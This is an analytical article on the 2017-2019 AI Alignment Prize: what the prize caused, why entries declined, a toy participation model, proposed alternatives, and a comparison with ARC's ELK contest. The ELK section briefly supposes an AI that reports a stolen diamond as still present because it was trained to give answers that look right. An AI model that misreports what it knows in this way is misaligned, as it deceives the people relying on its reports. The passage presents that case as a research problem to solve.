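Oesterheld had also been writing on decision theory before he entered, and he told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that he guessed it didn't hurt to try. This suggests that he submitted work he already had rather than writing something for the contest.

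| Winning work | Award | What is known about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| *Goodhart Taxonomy* | $5,000 | Garrabrant says he would probably not have finished it |
| *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* | $7,500 | Kosoy says she would probably not have written it, or only much later |
| Turner's two posts on whitelisting and clinginess | $2,500 | An application, a course project and a reader's criticism |
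| Everitt and Hutter's paper | $5,000 | Part of a longer line of research, and very probably under way before the round |
| Oesterheld's post and draft paper | $2,000 | He was already writing on the subject |
| The other 12 awards | $38,000 | No clear statement from the winners |

The two works with the best evidence that they would not exist without the prize received $12,500, or 21% of the total. If the posts Garrabrant had in mind include the four that won in round 2, the figure rises to $16,500. Most winners never said what they would have done without the prize, so these figures are not estimates of how much additional work it produced.

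Both Garrabrant and Kosoy describe the prize's effect on their writing rather than on their ideas. Garrabrant had already worked out most of his categories, and Kosoy was explaining a programme she was already pursuing. Mennen, too, had one of his winning ideas before the contest existed. Writing up an idea can matter a great deal, since nobody else can use an unpublished taxonomy, but prompting someone to write up an idea is a smaller achievement for a prize than causing them to have it.

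### People who did not win

Some of the clearest effects were on people who won nothing. Cook told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that his idea had been in the back of his mind for several months, and that the competition had prompted him to refine it and write it down. Another participant revived a blog after four years because the rules asked for a link instead of a comment. Without the prize, either piece might not have appeared.

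A reader called SilentCal said the prize had moved him to put some real effort into alignment, though he did not fully understand why. He was confident that the money was not the reason, and he thought anything worthwhile he posted on LessWrong would get feedback anyway. He guessed that the prize showed amateurs like him that serious researchers wanted their help. He had paid no attention to the first announcement. The list of winners made him think he should take part, possibly because he had once argued with one of them on LessWrong and considered that person an equal. He had not yet produced anything he could point to, so his comment is evidence only that he intended to contribute.

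A deadline could help Garrabrant finish a draft, but Charlie Steiner had no result to write up. He was reading philosophical work on reference, or how words and thoughts come to be about things, because he thought it was relevant to how an AI might learn goals. When Slepnev encouraged him to enter round 2, Steiner told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that he would err on the side of rushing a little, and added "prize working as intended". Slepnev later urged him to hurry. Steiner replied that the reading had turned out not to be useful, even as a starting point, and that his work would be ready when it was ready.

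Others never entered. A member of the LessWrong team said he would have needed about a month to write an entry he expected to win, and he had a job to do. The money would hardly have justified a month's work. Round 1 had about 40 entries, so a pool of $5,000 would have averaged around $125 per entry, and the $15,000 the organisers actually paid averaged no more than $375. Another reader considered writing more to try to win but did no extra work. Someone else had missed the last deadline and was looking forward to the next round when the prize closed.

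One reader said that after round 1 the prize seemed to reward the best alignment work of the past few months. He had wanted it to pay for research that would not otherwise happen, though he admitted that he might be alone in seeing that as its purpose. He had come to feel that entering was pointless, and he stopped thinking about the prize until he saw that it was over.

One participant suggested that about 30 people had tried alignment research early on who would not otherwise have done so. He got this number by subtracting the entries in the last round from those in the first. The difference measures how far participation fell, but not why anyone took part. Someone who entered only the first round might have been new to the subject or an experienced writer who already had a suitable post.

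### Whether the winners were already working on alignment

The LessWrong team member also claimed more generally that, as far as he could see, none of the winners of the 16 awards had a full-time project outside alignment. He said they either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention for the prize. There were actually 17 awards, so he had missed one.

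Turner replied that in round 3 he had been doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework. He also had no research funding during the academic year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant. This disproves the claim as stated, but one exception among 14 winners does little to change the general pattern. The affiliations the organisers published don't show whether the claim holds for the other winners, because a person without an affiliation may have a demanding job or enough savings not to need a job.

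Even if the claim had been entirely right, the prize could still have caused new work, because a salary pays for a researcher's time but does not determine what the researcher writes or publishes. Garrabrant and Kosoy, both at MIRI, were the two winners who said most clearly that the prize had led to new work. Turner, the exception, gave it the least credit. The critics may therefore have been wrong about which winners were least likely to change what they did, although three people are too few to establish a pattern.

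### Later influence

The best evidence that the winning work was valuable is what other people did with it. OpenAI researchers used Garrabrant's categories, researchers later tested Turner's penalty, and ALTER offered a prize for work on Kosoy's agenda. The prize itself also attracted some notice. The posts that link to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement include Larks's review of the year's alignment research and organisations, dated 18 December 2018. A link is weak evidence of approval, though, and the review came out before the judges had chosen the winners of round 4.

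None of this shows that the prize caused anything. The judges were trying to pick valuable work, so winning entries should have more influence than losing ones even if the prize had no effect on either. Turner's penalty would presumably have been just as useful to later researchers if he had never entered. After an award, people may also cite a paper because it is good, because the award drew their attention to it, or because its author was already well known.

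Comparing the winners with entries that narrowly missed an award would help to separate these causes. If the two groups were of similar quality but the winners received many more citations, the award itself would be a likely explanation. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the judges never published a ranking or a full list of entries. It would also measure only how winning affected work that already existed. Estimating how much new writing the contest caused would require knowing what people would have written without it.

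One participant suggested surveying everyone who had applied, since his own experience might not be typical. The organisers do not appear to have done so, and most of the testimony comes from people who were pleased or disappointed enough to comment. A survey soon after each round could have asked when people began their entries, what else they had been planning to do, and whether they would have finished without the deadline. The answers would still have been guesses about what would have happened without the prize, but they would have covered people who had no reason to volunteer a comment.

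## Why the prize stopped

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest in the post announcing the round 4 winners, which LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* dates to 20 January 2019. They wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation had slowed from round to round and they didn't think it was worth continuing "in its current form".

### Slepnev's reasons

A reader asked Mowshowitz and Slepnev whether they or Christiano had decided to end the prize, and what Christiano would do with the money he saved. Slepnev replied that he had suggested cancelling it and the others had agreed. He said he could not speak for them, but his main reason was that it was no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. He thought they had to either cancel the prize or change it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changing it. He did not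 say what would happen to the money.

Slepnev considered time the main burden. The prize didn't stop for lack of money, as he still thought it was a good use of money and said that the organisers could have offered more. Someone asked whether he meant the judges' time, his own or the participants', but he apparently didn't answer. The LessWrong wiki page assumes that he meant the organisers' time, which is plausible, since they read and compared all the entries and emailed comments to many of the participants.

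Slepnev's loss of enthusiasm better explains why the prize stopped when it did than judging time alone. Some of the later entries were long, but the judging was getting lighter as the number of entries fell. The hours probably felt less worthwhile when fewer people took part each time.

Mowshowitz did not give his own reasons. He promised to write up what he had learned from the prize, and told readers to pester him if he had not done so within a month. One reader reminded him about 12 hours before the month was up. The reader also complained that the three men had engaged very little with people's questions, and said that finding better ways to fund alignment research ought to be a priority. More reminders followed, and Mowshowitz put one in his calendar. Later, a reader looked through his posts since January and found nothing like the promised account. It is unclear whether he ever published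 one.

### The decline in entries

| Round | Entries | Length in months | Entries per month | Paid per entry | Entries per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 40 | 1.9 | 21 | $375 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 37 | 2.5 | 15 | $405 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 12 (participants) | 2.5 | 5 | $833 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | $2,000 | 2.5 |

Between the first round and the last, entries per month fell by about 90%, while the money paid per entry rose more than fivefold. The figures for round 1 are based on an assumed total of exactly 40 entries.

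Participation was about the same in rounds 1 and 2, fell by two-thirds in round 3, and was about the same in round 4. The monthly figures make the decline look steadier than it was. People tend to finish things just before a deadline, so doubling the length of a round doesn't necessarily double the number of entries.

The large drop also coincides with the switch from counting entries to counting participants. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) limited each person to one entry in round 4, so the last two figures both count people or teams. The earlier figures may include several entries by one person. If participants in round 2 submitted an average of one and a half entries each, for example, there were only about 25 of them, and participation fell to 12 by about half rather than two-thirds.

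Round 3 was also unusual in accepting anything posted since January. Over those six months, it attracted two participants per month, almost exactly the rate of round 4. This probably understates interest in round 3, since many people who wrote something between January and March had already entered it in round 2. But even on the least favourable count, most of the decline had happened before the organisers decided to stop.

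### Possible causes of the decline

Slepnev thought the prize's novelty had attracted many people to the first couple of rounds and then worn off. This fits the figures reasonably well, although a steady decline in novelty should also have caused a clear drop between rounds 1 and 2. A contest can also use up a backlog of existing work. Garrabrant had an unfinished draft, Mennen had an idea from the previous summer, and Cook had been thinking about his for months. Once such people had entered, they would have needed new ideas, with only a few months between deadlines to find them.

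A participant gave a different explanation. He thought many newcomers had tried alignment research early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could hope to write. He had felt this himself in round 2, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been his only motivation. Entries didn't drop in round 2, even though the first winners' work was public by mid-January. They dropped after a 67-page paper won round 2, so that paper may have been what put people off. The first list of winners made at least one reader think he should take part.

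Another commenter suspected that people did not want to compete with experienced researchers who already had funding. Unaffiliated writers won $4,000 of the $15,000 in round 1 but only $1,000 of the $15,000 in round 2. Anyone deciding in April 2018 whether to enter could see these results. In round 3, Kosoy, who already had two awards, and Turner, a graduate student, won the whole prize pool, and the other ten participants got nothing. The average of $833 per entry was therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer could expect.

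Slepnev also said that the prize offered little money or prestige. He thought people would rarely work for a chance of money unless the sum was "stupidly large", which would cause other problems. He saw more prestige as the real solution, but said it was hard to provide "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". A commenter pointed out that this did not explain why participation had declined. The prize was never very prestigious, and it offered more money from the second round on, so small rewards alone cannot explain the decline, though they may explain why few people entered.

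The lack of any promise about future rounds also doesn't explain the decline by itself, because the uncertainty was as great in round 1 as in round 4. It may still have made the decline worse. If people had expected prizes for several years, some might have started projects of six months or more, and those could have replaced the backlog.

Novelty and discouragement fit the timing best, and both may have contributed. Discouragement would be the more likely explanation if most of the people who stopped entering were newcomers who had lost once, and a used-up backlog would be more likely if most were established writers who had already entered their best ideas. The organisers could have checked their records to see who stopped.

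### Would entries have levelled off?

Slepnev expected the prize in its current form to get fewer and fewer entries. A commenter told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that they had too few data points to be confident of this. He argued that the number of entries should level off above zero, because each participant has a better chance of winning when fewer people enter. Another comment described the last two rounds as a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size and suggested that the large early rounds had set expectations too high.

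Slepnev answered that this wouldn't work because nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was a stronger incentive than money, but a contest loses prestige when it gets fewer entries, so the next round attracts even fewer.

A toy model shows how these two effects interact. The numbers are chosen for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose a round has *n* entrants with equal chances, a pool of $10,000, and prestige worth $20 to each entrant for every person who takes part. An entry costs $1,000 worth of effort. Each entrant then expects a net gain of

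10,000/n + 20n − 1,000

| Entrants | Expected cash | Prestige | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $200 | +$200 |
| 14 | $714 | $280 | −$6 |
| 25 | $400 | $500 | −$100 |
| 36 | $278 | $720 | −$2 |
| 45 | $222 | $900 | +$122 |

Entering is worthwhile with ten entrants, so more people join, but not with 25, so some leave. The net gain from entering is zero at about 14 and about 36 entrants. A contest that starts below 36 therefore settles near 14, and one that starts above 36 keeps growing, though in reality only until the prestige stops increasing. Slepnev's spiral does occur in this model, but it stops well above zero entrants because those who remain have a better chance at the money.

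The outcome depends on how much people care about the money. The number of entrants settles near 6 if people value a chance of cash at half its expected amount, but near 1, too few for a contest, if they value it at a tenth. Slepnev and his critic could therefore agree about prestige and still disagree about whether the prize would have survived.

The size of the promised pool also matters. In the model, if it exceeds $12,500, entering is worthwhile no matter how many others enter, so participation never shrinks. The organisers paid more than $12,500 in three of the four rounds but never promised more than $10,000. Promising the larger sum in advance might have attracted more people than adding money after the deadline.

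This model is only a way to think about the disagreement. In the model, every entrant is equally likely to win, but a few people won most of the money in the later rounds. The model also predicts that a contest with 37 entrants would grow slightly, but the real one shrank to 12.

The commenter also argued that the organisers could wait until a round produced no entry that deserved a prize, and cancel then without losing much. But since the second round they had promised to pay out at least $10,000 each time, so they would have had to pay for weak work or break the promise, unless they changed the rules beforehand. The last round gave no sign that good entries were running out, and the organisers paid out more in it than in any other round. They never published a target for participation. When the commenter asked what would have counted as success, Slepnev said only that he still thought the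 prize was a good use of money.

### Suggestions for a different prize

Readers discussing the closing announcement proposed many changes to the prize. The simplest was to accept nominations, so that authors would not have to submit their own work. This might have brought in good posts by people who were too modest or too busy to enter. But entering already required little more than a link, and most of the effort went into the writing. Nominations would probably have done more to help the judges find existing work than to prompt new work.

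A second proposal was to drop the fixed rounds and pay whenever a new advance met a subjective threshold. The commenter who suggested this thought there might be a tipping point at which a productive researcher could expect to live on prizes alone, and he did not think anyone had offered enough money to reach it. The AI Alignment Prize was far from that point. It paid roughly $51,000 a year, which might have supported one person who won everything. To give ten people a comparable income, a funder would have to pay at least ten times as much, and probably more, because prize income is uncertain.

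The same discussion produced a plan for two separate prizes. One would resemble conventional prizes in other fields and make alignment research more prestigious. The other would run continuously and pay people who could not get funding elsewhere. Its payments would be reduced by any salary, grant or other prize the person had already received for the work. If the judges valued a piece at $7,500, someone who had received $5,000 in salary for it would get $2,500.

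The deduction would have avoided paying twice for the same work, but it would have made the prize worth little to Garrabrant and Kosoy, the two MIRI researchers whose writing the prize had most clearly prompted. A salary for general research is also hard to divide between posts. If Garrabrant spent an afternoon finishing an old draft, it is not obvious how much of his pay to subtract.

One commenter wanted organisers to commit, when announcing a prize, to keep awarding it for a considerable time. He expected people to think differently if they were confident that an idea that took six months to develop would still earn a reward. He acknowledged that this would require a lot of both money and trust. The funder has to set the money aside before knowing whether the entries will be any good, and participants have to believe that it will still be there.

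Another reader thought the prize might work in the long run if it were held only every two years. This would take less of the organisers' time and let people develop new ideas between rounds. But beginners would go a long time without feedback, and a deadline two years away might not motivate anyone to finish a draft soon.

### Helping beginners instead

A LessWrong team member suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that did not win. Turner then described working on whitelisting in his spare time, and someone, almost certainly Slepnev, replied that he had got into the subject in much the same way. He said the replies had persuaded him that the money would be better spent on bringing more people into the field than on a prize for the best work. He thought there probably should not be a competition at all, because beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single chance at a large one.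 He suggested a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring, and planned to discuss it with others.

Several readers then suggested ways to reward mentors. A contest could pay a small extra prize to anyone who had given a newcomer significant help with an entry, though dishonest participants might name a friend who hadn't helped. Alternatively, each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, then earn slightly smaller sums by mentoring other winners. Under the existing rules, experienced researchers who helped newcomers were creating competitors for themselves, and this second scheme would have given them a reason to help anyway.

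One objection was that most people able to mentor were already doing so. Another reader argued that senior researchers were the field's scarcest resource, and that a prize persuading them to mentor more would leave them less time for research and evaluating grants. He recommended using their time better, such as by having them mentor teams instead of individuals. Newcomers could also help one another, read better introductory material, and learn general research skills from mentors in other fields.

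But there was at least some spare capacity for mentoring. A commenter who was evidently Kosoy offered about four hours a week to new researchers, especially those interested in her research agenda, but said she did not know how to reach the right people. Others encouraged her to write a post offering this. In this case, the difficulty was finding students rather than paying the mentor, and a prize would not have solved it.

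Someone else told Slepnev that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on research projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize, but did not explain how he had compared them. The two also have different aims, since a camp may succeed by teaching its participants a lot even if they publish nothing.

### The ELK prize

Christiano's Alignment Research Center ran its very different contest in early 2022, on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may have noticed the theft, but if its designers trained it to give answers that look right to people, it may say the diamond is still there. Participants had to propose a training method that would make the AI answer truthfully.

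| | AI Alignment Prize | ELK prize |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 months | about two months |
| Entries | about 99 | 197 |
| Main awards | 17 | 32 |
| Share of entries that won one | 17% | 16% |
| Smaller awards | none | 24 of $1,000 |
| Total paid | $60,000 | $274,000 |
| Average paid per entry | about $600 | about $1,400 |

The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest received almost twice as many entries in two months as the AI Alignment Prize did in four rounds. The chance of a main award was nearly the same in both contests, so better odds do not explain the difference. But ELK awards were larger, ranging from $5,000 to $20,000 and averaging about $7,800, compared with about $3,500 for the AI Alignment Prize. With honourable mentions, more than a quarter of the ELK proposals earned something, much as the LessWrong team member had wanted.

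The contest may also have been easier to enter. Entrants could check a new idea against known counterexamples before writing it up, whereas participants in the AI Alignment Prize first had to find a suitable question and guess whether the judges would care about it. The center also seems to have set each proposal's award separately instead of dividing a fixed pool. If so, an extra entrant did not reduce anyone else's expected award.

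The later contest offered larger prizes for a narrower problem, an organisation backed it, and the field had grown in the three years since the earlier prize closed. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Slepnev had expected that offering ten times the money would attract mostly bad entries. The center paid more than four times as much as the whole AI Alignment Prize and thought that about one proposal in six deserved at least $5,000, which counts somewhat against his view.

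But the ELK prize ran only once, so it does not show how to keep a contest going over later rounds, when the novelty could wear off. The center had evaluated 30 proposals from the first two weeks of January, and most of the 197 evidently arrived after that. The early awards may have attracted people, or most people may only have waited until the February deadline.

### When prizes are a good way to fund research

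In his essay *AI safety prizes* (31 July 2026), Oscar Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, a valid solution is easy to verify, and the contest brings a lot of publicity. If the winner is predictable, a funder can pay that person in advance instead. He cites the success of the autonomous vehicle challenges run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. They drew talent from many fields, and judges only had to see which car finished first.

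The AI Alignment Prize met these conditions poorly. Three people won much of the money, so a funder could have guessed some of the later winners and given them grants. The judges had no simple test of whether a piece advanced alignment, and the prize was little known outside LessWrong and related communities. But it found Turner, whom a funder would have been less likely to pick in advance, and a few such finds can make a contest useful even if most of its winners are predictable.

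Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a prize with detailed technical criteria. A panel of experts could judge by impression instead, but this would take up their time, and participants may learn to write what the panel likes. He suggests regular prizes for the best alignment paper, perhaps only for people outside the leading AI companies, who are more likely to need the money. He is more hopeful about prizes for hardware that can verify how a data centre uses its computing power, because a funder could specify in advance what a working device must do.

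He also notes that some people cannot afford to spend months on research in the hope of a prize, and others will not take the risk. For them, he suggests combining prizes with money up front. The LessWrong team member who could not spare a month to write an entry, for example, could have received a modest grant to cover that month and still competed for the prize.

Delaney also posted the essay on a forum as OscarD (2026), where a commenter called Austin replied that people who like prizes underestimate how much work it takes to get good entries. He said organisers have to approach likely participants, give fast feedback and make it easy to take part, and that a large pot of money matters much less. He thought the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten was very good at finding talented writers, while some very well-paid essay prizes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had not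 been that good. These are his impressions, but they support Slepnev's doubts about simply offering more money.

Slepnev and Mowshowitz had already done some of what Austin recommends. They gave feedback on drafts and, in the comments on the round 1 results, personally invited at least three readers to enter. One of them, Garrabrant, won again. These efforts did not prevent the later decline, and they took up time, which Slepnev considered the main burden. A paid organiser might have been able to keep up this work.

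Austin also liked the idea of an annual award, similar to a Nobel Prize, in which a trusted panel would choose the year's best safety work. He thought the prestige would matter more than the money. Another commenter replied that money can help create prestige. Slepnev had been unable to find a source of prestige for a new contest, and a large award is one way to get people to notice a prize with no history.

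A third commenter proposed a prize that would judge work long afterwards. It would cover ten years, and ten juries would judge each year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each jury would award $10 million to the people who had done most to make things go well, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries would know which ideas people had used, while the judges of the AI Alignment Prize could only guess a few weeks after each deadline. But the winners would have to support themselves in the meantime.
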